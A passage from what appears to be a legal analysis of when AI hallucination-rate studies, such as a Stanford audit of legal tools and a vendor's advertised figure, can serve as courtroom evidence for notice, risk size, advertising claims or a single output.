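The Stanford audit and the Pieces advertisement show how differently two published rates can meet these requirements. The right-hand column includes what Pieces later told reporters about its method:

| Requirement | Stanford audit of legal tools | Pieces's "<1 per 100,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and severity | Written definition, no grades of severity | "Severe" errors, with no unit in the figure |
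| Population and sample | Deliberately hard questions | Random clinical summaries |
| Version and settings | Product names and test dates, but some answers changed during testing | None in the figure |
| Abstentions | Counted together with unsupported answers | No count of omissions in the figure |
| Questions fixed in advance | Yes, almost all before testing | Unclear |
| Graders | People, who agreed on 85.4% of a sample | An AI system, then a physician; no measure of what the AI missed |
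| Independence | University researchers | The company itself |
| Data | Half released | None in the company's account |

Pieces did better on sampling because it checked summaries that hospitals were using. If it had published its definition, its sample size and the share of errors that its AI system missed, its figure might have been more useful to a hospital than one from a university study of invented cases. Without these details, nobody outside the company can tell whether the true rate is one in 100,000 or one in 1,000.

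The audit is strong where the advertisement is weak, and its main gap is the question mix.

### Matching the standard to the use

A court that demanded all eight requirements every time would exclude good evidence of notice, while one that demanded only a published percentage would accept bad evidence of frequency. How strict the court should be depends on what the rate is supposed to prove:

| Use | What the study most needs | What it can do without |
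|---|---|---|
| Notice | A recognizable kind of error in a similar product, reported before the harm | A random sample, narrow intervals, the same version |
| Size of the risk | A matching question mix and version, a count of abstentions, known grader error | Independence, if the data are open |
| Advertising | Evidence for the claim as customers would understand it, held before the company made it | A link to anyone's injury |
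| One particular output | The same version, settings and question, tested repeatedly | A sample of other users' questions |

Ten clear examples of reversed holdings may be enough to establish notice, even if the researchers chose every question because they expected the tool to fail.

When a court uses a hallucination rate to judge the size of a risk, it needs only enough precision to settle the decision at hand. In the earlier example, checking every answer was worth the cost at any rate above about 8.3%. An interval of 11% to 19% is therefore enough to show that checking was worthwhile, even though the exact rate remains uncertain. An interval of 8% to 20% is not quite enough, because its lower end falls just below the threshold.

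In advertising cases, the standard depends on what the company claimed. Suppose a vendor tests 100 answers, finds one hallucination and advertises 99% accuracy. By the same statistics as before, the hallucination rate could be as high as 4.7%, so the test supports a claim of about 95%. Under FTC policy, a seller is also liable for a claim's misleading meaning even if the claim has a true one. Commissioner Ferguson cited that policy in the IntelliVision case, reasoning that customers could take "zero gender or racial bias" to mean equal error rates. The FTC settlement bars IntelliVision from making such claims without "competent and reliable testing".

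Proving what a tool produced on one occasion is the most demanding use of a rate. In the earlier example of a missing log, the tool reversed the holding in 60 of 100 attempts at the lawyer's question, which gives an interval of about 50% to 70% for the reversal rate. If the lawyer turns 5% of correct answers into the wrong rule, the tool is about 95% likely to be the source of the mistake, even at a 50% reversal rate.

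### Must a study meet every requirement?

No published study of a legal tool meets all eight requirements, and a vendor could use the list to attack every number that a plaintiff offers. Most evidence is open to similar attack. A study that misses a requirement should be judged by whether one can put an upper limit on how much that could have changed its results.

Some gaps make a published rate less precise but still usable. A small sample widens the confidence interval by a known amount. If graders disagree on 15% of the answers, a reader can recalculate the rate with all the disputed answers counted as hallucinations, then with none. A test with too many hard questions can still be used if it reports a separate rate for each type of question. If a vendor ran the test itself but released the answers, its opponents can regrade them.

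Other gaps make a rate unusable as evidence of frequency, because the possible error is at least as large as the rate. This happens when nobody knows whether the rate counts claims or answers, or which model version the researchers tested. It also happens when the grader's false alarms outnumber the real errors and nobody checks them, or when the vendor ran many tests and published one. When researchers choose prompts because models have already failed on them, as OpenAI did for some of its 2026 figures, the result can be used to compare two models but can't be converted into a rate for ordinary use. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't fix any of these problems.

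A rate that falls short of this standard may still help prove notice. If a vendor's internal memo reports that "about 20%" of answers misstate cases, but doesn't define a misstatement or give a sample size, it is nearly useless as a measurement but strong evidence that someone at the company knew about the problem.

The objection is also much weaker when a vendor raises it about its own product. The vendor could draw 1,000 questions at random from last month's logs, have lawyers grade the answers for about $8,300 at the rates given earlier, and ask an outside auditor to check the work.
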